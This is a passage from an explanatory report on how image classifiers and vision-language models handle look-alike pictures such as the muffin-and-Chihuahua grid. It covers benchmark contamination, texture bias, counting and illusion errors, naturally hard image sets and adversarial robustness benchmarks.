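These are all small models, and Helm and Gurevych suggest that larger or later ones may be able to search a picture in several steps. No comparable results seem to have been published for the leading commercial models of 2026, so the dataset does not show how large a grid those models can read. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini are too old to show this either.

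### Whether the model has seen the answer

Another weakness of Zack's grid as a test is that it has been online since 2016, often with text that explains the joke. Training data taken from the internet may therefore include many copies of the picture and its solution, a problem known as contamination. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, an essay on GPT-4's exam results, calls "don't test on your training data" the cardinal rule of machine learning and argues that OpenAI may have broken it.

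In November 2023, Xin Eric Wang of the University of California, Santa Cruz, who later co-wrote the MultipanelVQA paper, put the photographs in the muffin grid in a different order to see whether GPT-4 was recalling the original. Quantum Bit reported that the model miscounted the pictures and mislabelled Chihuahuas it had identified correctly in the original grid. Wang suspected that it had memorised the answer. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, said people should be wary of testing on the training set.

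To see how the trial works, suppose a model always gives the published answer for the original grid, which has eight muffins and eight Chihuahuas, whatever arrangement it receives. There are 12,870 ways to place eight muffins in sixteen cells. If the arrangement is chosen at random, the model's answer is right for eight cells on average, the same as guessing. It is right for twelve or more cells in only 6.6% of the arrangements.

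An even better test would swap the Chihuahuas and muffins in the original grid. A model that recited the original labels from memory would then score 0 out of 16, and one that guessed would score about 8, while one that read the cells could still score 16. A score well below 8 would be strong evidence of recall, because poor image recognition alone shouldn't push the score below chance.

Wang's trial was less clear-cut. The report gives no score for the rearranged grid, and a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, so some of the change may have been chance. Other users' experiments suggest that grids in general are part of the problem. GPT-4 also made many errors on a three-by-three grid, but it got five out of five right when someone sent pictures separately. Five correct answers are still compatible with an error rate of up to 45%. One user got a correct answer by telling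 the model to take a deep breath and think step by step. In that answer the model mentioned a famous meme, which suggests that the joke was in its training data but not that it copied the solution.

Written tests can be rearranged too. *Training on the Benchmark Is Not All You Need* (2024) takes a multiple-choice question and compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the text with its options in different orders. Four options have 24 possible orders. If the model assigns a much higher probability to the published order than to the other 23, its training data probably included the question in that form. Among 35 open-source language models, the Qwen family showed the most leakage of this kind. The benchmarks were all text, so this isn't evidence that Qwen 2.5 VL was trained on Yao's muffin photographs, although they had been online for years.

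Rearranging the cells tests only for memory of the whole grid. A model could also have learned the individual photographs, each near the word "muffin" or "Chihuahua", and those would be just as familiar in a new order. MultipanelVQA has the same limitation, because the researchers built its new canvases from photographs in datasets that were already public.

The rotation and blur in Helm and Gurevych's dataset don't remove this problem either. They change nearly every pixel, so a program that searched for exact copies would fail. But developers often train networks on flipped and rotated pictures so that the networks learn to give the same answer for each version, as Togootogtokh and Amartuvshin did with their muffins. A network that had learned a photograph upright would probably still benefit when tested on the altered version.

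Written tests have a similar weakness. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Catch me if you can!*, trained a fairly small language model on test questions they had reworded or translated into another language. The model then matched GPT-4 on major benchmarks, yet OpenAI's own method for detecting contamination found none in its training data. A check for identical image files would likewise miss a muffin picture that had been turned upside down.

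Contamination could have raised Qwen's score of 89.5% on single pictures and contributed to GPT-4's sixteen correct answers on a grid taken from a website. It can't easily explain Qwen's fall from 89.5% to 57.75%, because the same sixteen photographs appear at every grid size. If Qwen had memorized them, that helped little once each photograph had shrunk to about twenty tokens.

The direct remedy is to photograph new muffins and dogs, crop them as closely as Zack's, and compare the model's scores on the two sets. If it scores much better on the old pictures even though they are no easier to tell apart, it has probably seen them before. The new set has to stay private. OpenAI concluded in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, about a popular programming test, that developers can hardly avoid contamination when a test is public and widely discussed. One warning sign was that its model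 GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible.

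## Different images that a model treats as the same

Even new photographs of muffins and dogs would test only the resemblances that people notice. A network compares pictures differently from people, so it may easily tell look-alikes apart but confuse two pictures that nobody would think are similar.

### Similar in pixels, in embeddings and to the eye

The difference between two pictures' pixel values is a poor guide to how different they look to people. If a chessboard pattern with squares one pixel wide moves one pixel to the left, every pixel switches between black and white, but a person sees the same chessboard. Converting a photograph to greyscale also changes most of its pixel values, yet Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, found that people and four networks recognised greyscale copies as well as the originals.

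An important change to an image can affect very few pixels. In a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a dog, a fifth leg 10 pixels wide and 60 high covers 600 of the 50,176 pixels, or 1.2%.

Researchers often compare embeddings by their cosine similarity. To calculate it, multiply each number in one embedding by the matching number in the other, add the products, and divide by the lengths of both embeddings. (The length is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers.) The result is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In the invented classifier from the start of this report, cropping out a muffin's paper case changed the embedding from (2, 1, 3) to (2, 0, 3). The cosine similarity of these two is

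(2 × 2 + 1 × 0 + 3 × 3) / (√14 × √13) = 0.96.

The two pictures have very similar embeddings, although the classifier labels one "muffin" and the other "Chihuahua". A small difference between embeddings can decide the label if the classifier gives it enough weight. Later steps can in principle tell two pictures apart unless their embeddings are identical. Each network has its own embeddings, so a pair of pictures may be close together in one network and far apart in another.

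The only way to measure how similar two images look to people is to ask them. Zack's pictures score high on this measure, but they were not hard for every program. Three of the services that Yao tried in 2017 apparently labeled each of the seven muffins as some kind of food.

### When an important change makes no difference

A classifier should label a photo of a Chihuahua "Chihuahua" whether the dog is on the left or the right, in sun or in shade. This insensitivity to changes is called invariance, and it becomes excessive when the picture changes in a way that matters and the label stays the same.

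Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, give a formal definition. Let D(*x*) be the classifier's label for a picture *x*, and let o(*x*) be the correct label, for instance a person's. Two pictures *x* and *x*\* reveal excessive invariance if

o(*x*) ≠ o(*x*\*) but D(*x*) = D(*x*\*).

Perturbed images, which are better known, show the opposite fault: the correct label stays the same and the classifier's label changes.

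The researchers produced such pairs by building a classifier that can run backwards. It converts a picture into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information. An ordinary network discards information, so nobody can fully recover a picture from its scores. The reversible classifier chooses a label using only 1,000 of its numbers, which are the scores for ImageNet's labels. For a photograph with 150,528 numbers, the other 149,528 would not affect the label.

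The researchers then joined the scores from one photograph and the ignored numbers from another into one list and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same thousand scores as the first. Doing this with a muffin's scores and a Chihuahua's ignored numbers should produce a picture that looks like a Chihuahua but that the classifier labels a muffin, with the same percentages as the original muffin photograph.

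The reversible classifier was about as accurate on ImageNet as VGG19, the network that Togootogtokh and Amartuvshin later reused for their muffin images. Its error rate was 29.5%, compared with 28.7% for VGG19. The researchers also produced approximate versions of the effect in an ordinary network, ResNet-152, by adjusting a picture step by step until its scores matched those of another picture.

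Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training method, which rewards a classifier for assigning a high probability to the right label. Once a few features are enough for that, using the others adds little to the reward. Testing the classifier on the same kinds of pictures won't reveal that it ignores those other features. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained a network to tell whether a point lay on a small sphere or on a larger one around it, both in 100 dimensions. The network was 100% accurate, but they could still move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's answer.

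All of these pairs were made by calculation. They show that the scores leave out most of what distinguishes one picture from another, but not how often this causes mistakes with photographs from a camera.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers trained to withstand small, calculated changes to images were more prone to excessive invariance than classifiers without this training. The training teaches a classifier to keep its answer when an image changes slightly, but a slight change sometimes alters the correct answer.

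### Fur, crumb and outline

The image classifiers of the 2010s ignored much of a picture and relied largely on texture. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with pictures in which an object's shape contradicts its surface, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made the pictures with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, gave the cat a score of 63.9% for "Indian elephant". The next-highest scores were for "indri" (a lemur) and "black swan".

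People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and then picked one of 16 categories. The researchers converted the networks' labels into the same categories and counted how often the answers matched the shape.

| | Answers that follow the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The remaining answers in the table match the texture. The percentages exclude answers that matched neither shape nor texture. There were many of these because style transfer had made some pictures hard for both people and networks to recognize.

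The preference for texture came from the training pictures rather than the design of the network. In ordinary photographs, texture is often enough to identify an object. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an object's outline, still had the correct ImageNet label among its top five for 70% of photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the whole ImageNet collection in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer revealed the object. On these pictures, the restricted network had the correct label among its top five only 10% of the time. A new ResNet-50 trained on the repainted collection followed shape in 81% of its answers, compared with 22% for one trained on the original photographs.

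This may help explain why a picture that fools people needn't fool a network. Chihuahuas and muffins look alike because of how their dark spots are arranged, which is a similarity in shape, but fur and crumb have different textures. A network that relies on texture should do well with a large, sharp close-up and lose that advantage when the picture shrinks to a thumbnail. But the four networks in the table date from 2012 to 2015, and their percentages don't apply to today's vision-language models.

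### Pairs that one network separates and another confuses

In the opposite case, people immediately see the difference between two photographs that a network hardly distinguishes. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to search for such pairs automatically.

"Eyes Wide Shut? Exploring the Visual Shortcomings of Multimodal LLMs" (2024) compared two vision encoders, the networks that turn pictures into embeddings. CLIP learned by matching pictures with their captions, and many open-source vision-language models used it as their encoder. DINOv2 learned from pictures alone. The researchers ran photographs from two large collections through both encoders and kept the pairs whose embeddings had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. The low similarity in DINOv2 suggests that the two photographs in a pair look different, even though CLIP gives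 them nearly the same embedding.

People then inspected the pairs and wrote questions about what differed, for example whether a dog faces left or right, or whether a butterfly's wings are open or closed. Captions seldom mention these details, which may be why CLIP represents them poorly. The resulting test, MMVP, has 150 pairs and 300 questions. It can't include differences that both encoders miss, because the search would never find them.

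The models received each question separately, with two possible answers, and scored a point only if they were right about both pictures in a pair. A random guess is right half the time for each picture, so guessing scores ½ × ½ = 25% instead of 50%.

Paired scoring lowers the chance level, but its greater advantage is that it reveals when a model cannot tell the pictures apart. Such a model tends to give the same answer for both. If the correct answers differ, it gets exactly one right, which scores 50% when questions are counted separately and zero when both answers in a pair must be correct.

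| How the model answers | Questions right | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin for every picture | 50% | 25% |
| Gives the same answer for both pictures | 50% | 0% |
| Reads 40% of pairs, gives the same answer twice for the rest | 70% | 40% |
| Is right about each picture 80% of the time, independently | 80% | 64% |

The same rule would improve a muffin test. A program that always answers "muffin" scores 65% on a collection in which 65% of the images are muffins. It would score zero if the tester paired every muffin with a Chihuahua and gave credit only when the program labeled both correctly.

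In late 2023, GPT-4V and Google's Gemini were the only models in the study that scored above the 25% expected from random guessing. GPT-4V got 38.7% of pairs right. It may have told the pictures apart in about 39% of pairs and given the same answer twice for the rest. If it instead guessed at random on the pairs it couldn't tell apart, it told the pictures apart in only about 18% of pairs, the share *s* for which *s* + (1 − *s*)/4 = 0.387. LLaVA, an open-source model that uses CLIP, got 5.5% of pairs right. A score so far below 25% suggests that it usually gave both pictures the same answer.

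Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly, or about 13 mistakes in 300 questions. GPT-4V's score is the share of pairs it got right, not questions, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But even if every human mistake fell in a different pair, people would have got 91% of the pairs right, still more than 50 points above GPT-4V.

Tong and colleagues trace the models' mistakes to the encoder. They sorted the questions into nine types, such as direction, number and colour, and compared how well CLIP and the language models did on each. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP, but only 0.31 for GPT-4V. When they gave LLaVA DINOv2's embeddings as well as CLIP's, its score rose from 5.5% to 16.7%. The same change raised the improved LLaVA-1.5's score only from 24.7% to 28.0%, or five more pairs.

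So the encoder seems to explain only some of the failures. A cosine similarity above 0.95 doesn't prove that CLIP has lost the difference between two images, as the cropped muffin shows, and the later stages may fail to use the small difference that remains. The pairs are also a biased sample, because the researchers picked them for being pairs that CLIP confuses. A model built on CLIP would do better with photographs chosen at random.

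### An extra leg

A model sometimes treats an altered picture like the original because it has learned the usual answer. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things and asked models to count. They gave 68 mammals a fifth leg and 23 birds a third leg, added a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and removed pieces from chessboards. People checked the generated pictures and discarded the unclear ones. The questions were neutral, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

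Five leading models of early 2025 answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered pictures, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers would have been correct for the unaltered versions.

That average somewhat overstates the models' performance because one of its seven tasks consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, where the models scored 50.9%, about as well as guessing. They averaged 11.4% on the other six tasks, which all require counting, and 2.1% on counting animals' legs.

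The perfect score on unaltered pictures is also weak evidence that legs were being counted. A program that recognised a puma and recalled that pumas have four legs would be right without counting. It would get every altered puma wrong, which is close to what happened.

People had little difficulty with most of this. Under time limits, they scored between about 45% and 96%, depending on the conditions, and they could count the legs almost perfectly in two seconds.

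OpenAI's GPT-5, which the researchers added later, averaged 30.7%. It counted chess pieces correctly 84.7% of the time but animals' legs only 4.8% of the time. These results are from 2025 and may not hold for current models. *CounterCount* (2026) also studies how prior knowledge affects counting.

### Missing the leg or expecting four

A model that answers "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has may have failed to detect the extra leg, or it may have detected the leg and still given the usual number for a dog. A tester can separate these explanations by changing the context that makes "four" the likely answer while keeping the legs the same.

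Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above each picture. Average accuracy fell from 17.05% to 12.56%, although the stripes and legs had not changed. When the researchers instead removed the background, which helps to identify the subject, accuracy rose to 38.14% and the share of expected answers fell from 75.7% to 35.1%. Expectation therefore accounts for a good part of the errors. Telling the models to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from the picture raised accuracy by less than two percentage points.

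The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish four-legged from five-legged animals, using embeddings from the vision encoder of LLaVA-OneVision-S, a small open-source model. The classifier was right 95.3% of the time. The complete model, which uses the same encoder, was right 49.7% of the time, because it answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. Under paired scoring it would get less than 1%. A simple classifier could still tell the animals apart 89.1% of the time from the last layer of the model's language part, so the information reached that layer but had almost no effect on the answer.

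The 95.3% may overstate how well the encoder represents legs. An image generator had added the fifth leg to the animals, and the simple classifier may have learned to detect traces of the editing. A second experiment avoided this problem by using four or five plain rectangles drawn by a program. The simple classifier was right 99.4% of the time, but the complete model was right only 65.5% of the time. Nobody expects a picture to contain four rectangles rather than five, so the model was evidently bad at counting even without a misleading expectation.

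Warning a model about the trick gives a less clear result. The researchers showed two models a labelled image of a normal animal and a labelled image of one with an extra leg, and told them that the next animal had an unusual number of legs.

| Model and question | Correct | Usual number of legs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, question only | 9.5% | 79.7% |
| GPT-4.1, examples and hint | 60.8% | 30.4% |
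| o4-mini, question only | 0.2% | 97.3% |
| o4-mini, examples and hint | 8.3% | 13.0% |

OpenAI's o4-mini mostly stopped giving the usual number but rarely gave the right one. Nearly four fifths of its answers were wrong in some other way, so expectation can't have been its only problem. GPT-4.1 improved a lot, but this doesn't prove that it had begun to count. A model that responded to the hint by answering "five" for every animal would be right about all 68 mammals, or 75% of the set. Giving the same hint before some images of normal animals would have shown whether the model was guessing this way.

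Making a model mark what it counts is more effective. Moondream-2B, a very small model, outputs the position of each object it finds, and the researchers counted the positions. This count was correct for 74.4% of the animals, a far higher rate than GPT-5's. The extra legs were therefore clear enough for a small model to find when it had to answer with locations.

Expectations can also come from the picture itself. In another task, the models had to count the marks in one cell of a grid whose other cells followed a regular pattern. The researchers had invented the patterns, so no model could have learned them from the internet, but 43% of the answers still gave the number that would have fit the pattern. Gemini Pro's alternating list of dogs and fried chicken may have had a similar cause.

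### Illusions that are not there

Optical illusions are another source of near-identical pairs. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on their ends point in different directions. A model's answer that the lines are equal may come from comparing their lengths, or from matching the famous figure to an explanation in its training data.

In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) separated these possibilities by drawing figures that resemble famous illusions but contain no trick, so a person only has to describe what is there. One has Müller-Lyer arrows of plainly different lengths. Another is an ordinary duck instead of the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit.

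Ullman tested eight models on ten illusions, look-alikes of them that were not illusions, and simplified controls. The three leading models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro, reported most of the look-alikes as illusions, and might say that two clearly unequal lines were the same length. They also reported illusions in some of the controls, which Ullman had included only to check that the models could answer the basic question. When the question began "In the following visual illusion", they treated nearly all the look-alikes as illusions, but this is weaker evidence because the question falsely called those images illusions.

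The test used only ten figures, and Ullman scored the answers by how closely they matched a person's, because "accurate" has no clear meaning for an illusion. But poor vision doesn't easily explain the models' mistakes, since the differences between the images were large. A tester could apply the same idea to Zack's joke by filling all sixteen cells with Chihuahuas and asking what each one shows. A model that reported muffins would be describing the original meme instead of the image it was given.

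### What newer models get right and wrong

In *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, Watanabe (2026) put similar questions to two current Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. He drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions. Each illusion had a reversed version, in which the misleading parts favour the other answer, and a control without those parts. The models answered with and without "thinking", a stage of written reasoning before the reply.

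The wording of the question greatly affected how often the models gave the illusory answer. The table shows the rates, with the Müller-Lyer questions as examples.

| Model | "Which line is actually longer?" | "The two lines are the same length. Even so, which line looks longer?" |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 13% | 71% |
| Haiku 5.5, thinking | 3% | 81% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.4% | 89% |
| Sonnet 5.5, thinking | 0.6% | 87% |

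One line does look longer to people, so the answers in the last column aren't mistakes. They could come from the drawing itself or from text about how people react to such drawings. The reversed versions help separate these, because a model that always answers "top" would choose the illusory side half the time across the normal and reversed pictures. When told the truth and asked how the picture looked, Sonnet with thinking chose that side in 85% of the answers that named a side, so its answers did depend on the drawing. Haiku without thinking did so in only 55%, which is close to chance.

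When one line or disc in a control image was 10% larger, or one grey was lighter, Sonnet also detected the difference in at least 99% of cases, as did Haiku with thinking. The leading models Ullman tested had made mistakes on figures about as simple.

But for five figures the models reported the illusion in the controls too. One is the Kanizsa triangle, in which three discs with wedges cut out seem to form the corners of a white triangle. In the control the wedges face outwards and the triangle disappears, yet the models still reported one in 90% to 100% of their answers. They also reported a spiral in a figure of plain rings, and movement in three patterns that look motionless to people.

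Watanabe attributes these answers to recognition of the figure rather than to the illusion's effect. Results from a check before the main experiment support him, because summaries of the models' reasoning included the illusion's name and typical answer before the models replied. However, he didn't collect answers from people, who might reasonably say that three discs mark out a triangle whichever way the wedges face.

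Even the newest models can still mistake a harmless figure for the famous one it resembles, although they no longer do so with simple lines and discs. This experiment doesn't show whether they would pass Ullman's harder version. Watanabe's controls with a real difference had no misleading parts, while Ullman kept the arrowheads and made the lines unequal, so a model has a reason to recall the usual answer even though the picture contradicts it.

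## Three meanings of "adversarial"

People may use "adversarial" for both Watanabe's figures, which he drew without consulting a model, and the pairs of photographs that Tong and colleagues chose because CLIP could hardly tell them apart. A low score means different things in these two cases. People also use the word for photographs that a program has changed slightly to make a model make a mistake.

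In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is any input an attacker designs to make a model give a wrong answer. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers usually study a narrower kind, in which the attacker makes a small change to an existing picture. Zack's grid meets neither definition, because she had no model in mind.

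| | Look-alikes | Selected hard images | Perturbed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who searches? | A person | A program, then people | A program |
| Over what? | Photographs of different things | Many unaltered photographs | Small changes to one photograph |
| Against which model? | None | One fixed model | Usually the model under test |
| Example | Zack's grid | ImageNet-A | The RobustBench leaderboard |

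The model in the third row affects any comparison between two systems. Zack's grid wasn't made to be harder for one system than for another. Every system is tested on the same set of selected hard images, but the set is hardest for the model used to select them and for others that make similar mistakes. With perturbed images, the program searches again for each model, so two models with the same score have usually been tested on different pictures.

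### Photographs that one network got wrong

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 images selected for being hard. The researchers began with 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, chosen so that any confusion between them would be a gross mistake, such as calling a Persian cat a candle, rather than a forgivable one, such as calling a Norwich terrier a Norfolk terrier. The list includes "Chihuahua" but not "muffin".

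The researchers downloaded photographs that users had labelled on sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. They ran each one through two versions of ResNet-50, the network that classified Geirhos's cat as an elephant. Each version classified ten crops of the photograph. If either version got any crop right, or gave the correct label a probability above 15%, the researchers deleted the photograph. They then limited each type of mistake to 15 photographs, because some confusions, such as Persian cat and lynx, were very common. Finally, graduate students who had memorised the labels selected clear photographs with only one possible answer.

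The paper gives the numbers for dragonflies:

| Stage | Photographs left |
|---|---|
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| After the ResNet-50 filter | 8,925 |
| After limiting repeated mistakes | 1,452 |
| After selection by hand | 80 |

The filter removed 89% of the dragonfly photographs and left 80. The filtering networks may have been right about as many as 89% of the originals, but they must score zero on the remaining 80, because a photograph was kept only if both networks got it wrong. Someone who saw only that score might conclude that ResNet-50 can't recognise dragonflies.

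Hendrycks and colleagues also trained a new ResNet-50, which got 2.17% of ImageNet-A right. It presumably did slightly better than zero because no two training runs produce exactly the same mistakes. Classifiers usually score 90% or more on ordinary ImageNet pictures with the same 200 labels.

The results for other designs are more informative, because nobody had selected the photographs to fool them. If another network recognises 89% of all dragonfly photographs and its mistakes are unrelated to ResNet-50's, it should also recognise about 89% of the selected ones. If it makes exactly the same mistakes, it should recognise none. DenseNet-121, which has a different design, scored 2.16% on ImageNet-A, so its mistakes overlapped heavily with ResNet-50's.

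Some of this overlap comes from what the networks learned from the same training pictures. After viewing tens of thousands of candidates, the researchers concluded that classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. The classifiers also relied heavily on colour and texture. For different frames of a swimming alligator, the classifier's answers included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

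Later and larger networks recovered some of the lost accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.8% |
| ResNet-50, newly trained | 2.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on about 14 million pictures | 11.4% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

More training pictures helped, but changes to the model's design helped more. Training on ImageNet-A itself did not help. A ResNet-50 trained further on 80% of the collection still scored below 2% on the rest.

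The rise to 28.2% is hard to interpret, because a network can gain on ImageNet-A either by making fewer mistakes or by making as many mistakes as ResNet-50 on different photographs. DeiT-base is a vision transformer and doesn't use the sliding masks of the other networks in the table, so part of its score may come from making different mistakes. It also dates from the end of 2020, so its result doesn't show how current models would score. Their scores would be harder still to interpret, because the photographs have been public for years and may be in the training data.

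The researchers used the same method to collect pictures that fit none of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The collection, ImageNet-O, has 2,000 pictures, all of which a ResNet-50 had labelled with high confidence. Low confidence should be a warning that a picture fits none of the labels, but ResNet-50's confidence separated these pictures from ordinary ones no better than chance. That result, too, is largely due to how the pictures were chosen.

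### Hard for a network and hard for a person

The researchers estimated that the graduate students could label about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly, while the networks got 2% right. But the dataset included only photographs that ResNet-50 got wrong and a person found clear. Both criteria widened the gap, which would be smaller on photographs that nobody had checked for clarity.

In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) measured how hard pictures are for people, without using a model to select the pictures. They took 2,500 photographs from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet, a test set of household objects that people photographed in their own homes. A photograph appeared on a screen for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. A patterned image then replaced it to stop the viewer from processing it further. The viewer chose from 50 labels,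 with no time limit.

A picture's minimum viewing time is the shortest of these durations at which at least half the viewers recognised the object. Pictures with short times tend to be typical examples of their class, while those with long times more often have odd lighting, blur or something in front of the object.

After removing faulty items, the researchers had 200,382 answers about 4,771 photographs. That is plenty to describe a whole collection but not to rank single photographs, because only seven people saw each one at each duration. If 40% of all people could recognise a certain photograph in 50 milliseconds, there would still be a 29% chance that at least four of the seven would recognise it.

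The timings are also approximate. Most participants worked online, and many of their monitors seem to have shown the briefest flashes for about twice as long as intended. In a controlled laboratory repeat with 200 of the photographs, accuracy at 17 milliseconds was half what it was online. People in the laboratory were right nearly 100% of the time when they had ten seconds to look.

ImageNet and ObjectNet are about equally hard for people, and nearly 90% of the score on such tests comes from pictures that people find easy. Classifiers do much worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, so a collection can be difficult for them without being difficult for people.

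The two kinds of difficulty still overlap. Models were much less accurate on the photographs that people took longer to recognise. Within most model families, larger versions improved on the easy photographs but hardly at all on the hard ones. CLIP, the encoder that confused the pairs in MMVP, was an exception. Three measurements taken from networks together accounted for about half of the variation in how hard the photographs were for people.

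These viewing times don't apply directly to muffins and Chihuahuas, because Mayo and colleagues chose 50 kinds of object that were as unlike one another as possible, while Zack looked for images that resembled each other. A muffin thumbnail may well take people longer to recognize than a typical ImageNet photograph, but Yao's trial suggests that it wouldn't necessarily be hard for a model.

### Changes too small to notice

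A perturbed image starts as an ordinary photograph that the model labels correctly. A program then looks for a small change that makes the model mislabel it. To compare results, researchers have to agree on how large the change can be.

Let *x* be the photograph, written as a list of colour values from 0 to 1, and let Δ be the list of amounts to add to them. The most common rule permits every change in which no single value moves by more than ε:

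|Δᵢ| ≤ ε for every *i*.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 1/255 lets each value change by one step up or down. At ε = 8/255, every value can change by up to about 3% of the range from darkest to brightest. A different rule limits the length of the whole change, √(Δ₁² + Δ₂² + …), so it allows large changes to a few pixels.

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures for which the classifier gives the correct label *y* to *x* + Δ for every permitted Δ. If even one permitted change produces a wrong label, the picture counts as an error. The unaltered picture is one of the permitted versions, so robust accuracy can't be higher than ordinary accuracy on the same pictures.

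Nobody can check every version. Each of the 150,528 values can stay the same or move one step up or down, so there are up to 3^150,528 versions, a number with almost 72,000 digits. Trying versions at random doesn't help much either, as a simple classifier shows.

Suppose this classifier computes the lead of "muffin" over "Chihuahua" by multiplying each of the 150,528 values by a weight and adding the products. Every weight is either 0.001 or −0.001. A change Δ then alters the lead by

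*w*₁Δ₁ + *w*₂Δ₂ + … + *w*ₙΔₙ.

The worst case for the muffin is that every value moves by the full ε in the direction that reduces the lead. No product then cancels another, and for ε = 1/255 the total is

150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 = 0.59.

If each value instead moves up or down at random, most of the products cancel. The typical size of a sum of *n* such random terms grows with √*n* rather than *n*, so the lead changes by about

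√150,528 × 0.001 × 1/255 = 0.0015.

The worst change therefore has 388 times the effect of a typical random one, although both move every value by exactly one step. In the invented example at the start of this report, the uncropped muffin led by 0.7. A worst-case change of 1/255 would cut that lead to 0.11, and one of 2/255 would put the Chihuahua ahead by 0.48. A typical random change would have to move each value by about 460 steps to remove the same lead, which is impossible because the full range is only 255 steps.

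A deep network doesn't compute its scores with one weighted sum, so these figures don't apply to ResNet-50. They do show why testing with random noise, such as the grain from a cheap camera, can't replace testing robust accuracy. A classifier may be almost unaffected by random noise and still fail under a calculated change of the same size.

### The best robust accuracy so far

Because nobody can try every change, an evaluation reports the accuracy under the worst changes it finds. If the search is weak, the classifier looks more robust than it is. RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, therefore uses AutoAttack, a standard combination of several searches. *RobustBench*, the paper that describes the leaderboard, still invites outside evaluations, especially where AutoAttack flags that a result may be too high.

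The choice of search can change a classifier's score by several percentage points. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four robust classifiers under AutoAttack and under a simpler search with 100 steps. On the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures and with the same limit of 4/255, a ResNet-101 scored 46.5% under the simpler search and 42.2% under AutoAttack. Swin-L, the strongest of the four, scored 63.9% under the simpler search and 62.3% under AutoAttack.

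In July 2026, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 robust models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the most robust model in each category. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of very small pictures with 10 and 100 labels.

| Test pictures | Permitted change to each value | Accuracy without changes | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
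| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

These seem to be the best established figures, but the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so someone may have reported a higher one elsewhere since. Sources also disagree about first place on CIFAR-10. Bunzel gives it to a version of WideResNet-94-16 that uses a technique called MeanSparse, while *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a WideResNet-94-16 from another team. The 62.3% for Swin-L doesn't count as a new ImageNet record, because a sample of 1,000 pictures has a margin of error of about three points.

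On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, adversarial changes make the best model mislabel about one in five of the pictures it otherwise labels correctly. The permitted change is twice as large on CIFAR-10, so the two robust accuracies aren't directly comparable. A model's robust accuracy at 4/255 only sets an upper limit on its robust accuracy at 8/255.

Most of these models became robust through adversarial training, which adds perturbed images to the training pictures but lowers accuracy on unaltered ones. The most robust model classifies 78.80% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, 12.2 points below the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison. Part of this gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared each robust ImageNet model with an ordinary network of the same or nearly the same design, the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate.

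For some uses, the protection is not worth the loss of accuracy. An app that sorts holiday photographs would make more mistakes every day to guard against an attacker who may not exist. The loss could be easier to justify for a filter that people have a reason to evade.

### When a small change should change the answer

Robust accuracy counts any change of label within the limit as a mistake. This assumes that no permitted change to the image alters the correct label, and whether that is true depends on how well the limit matches what people see.

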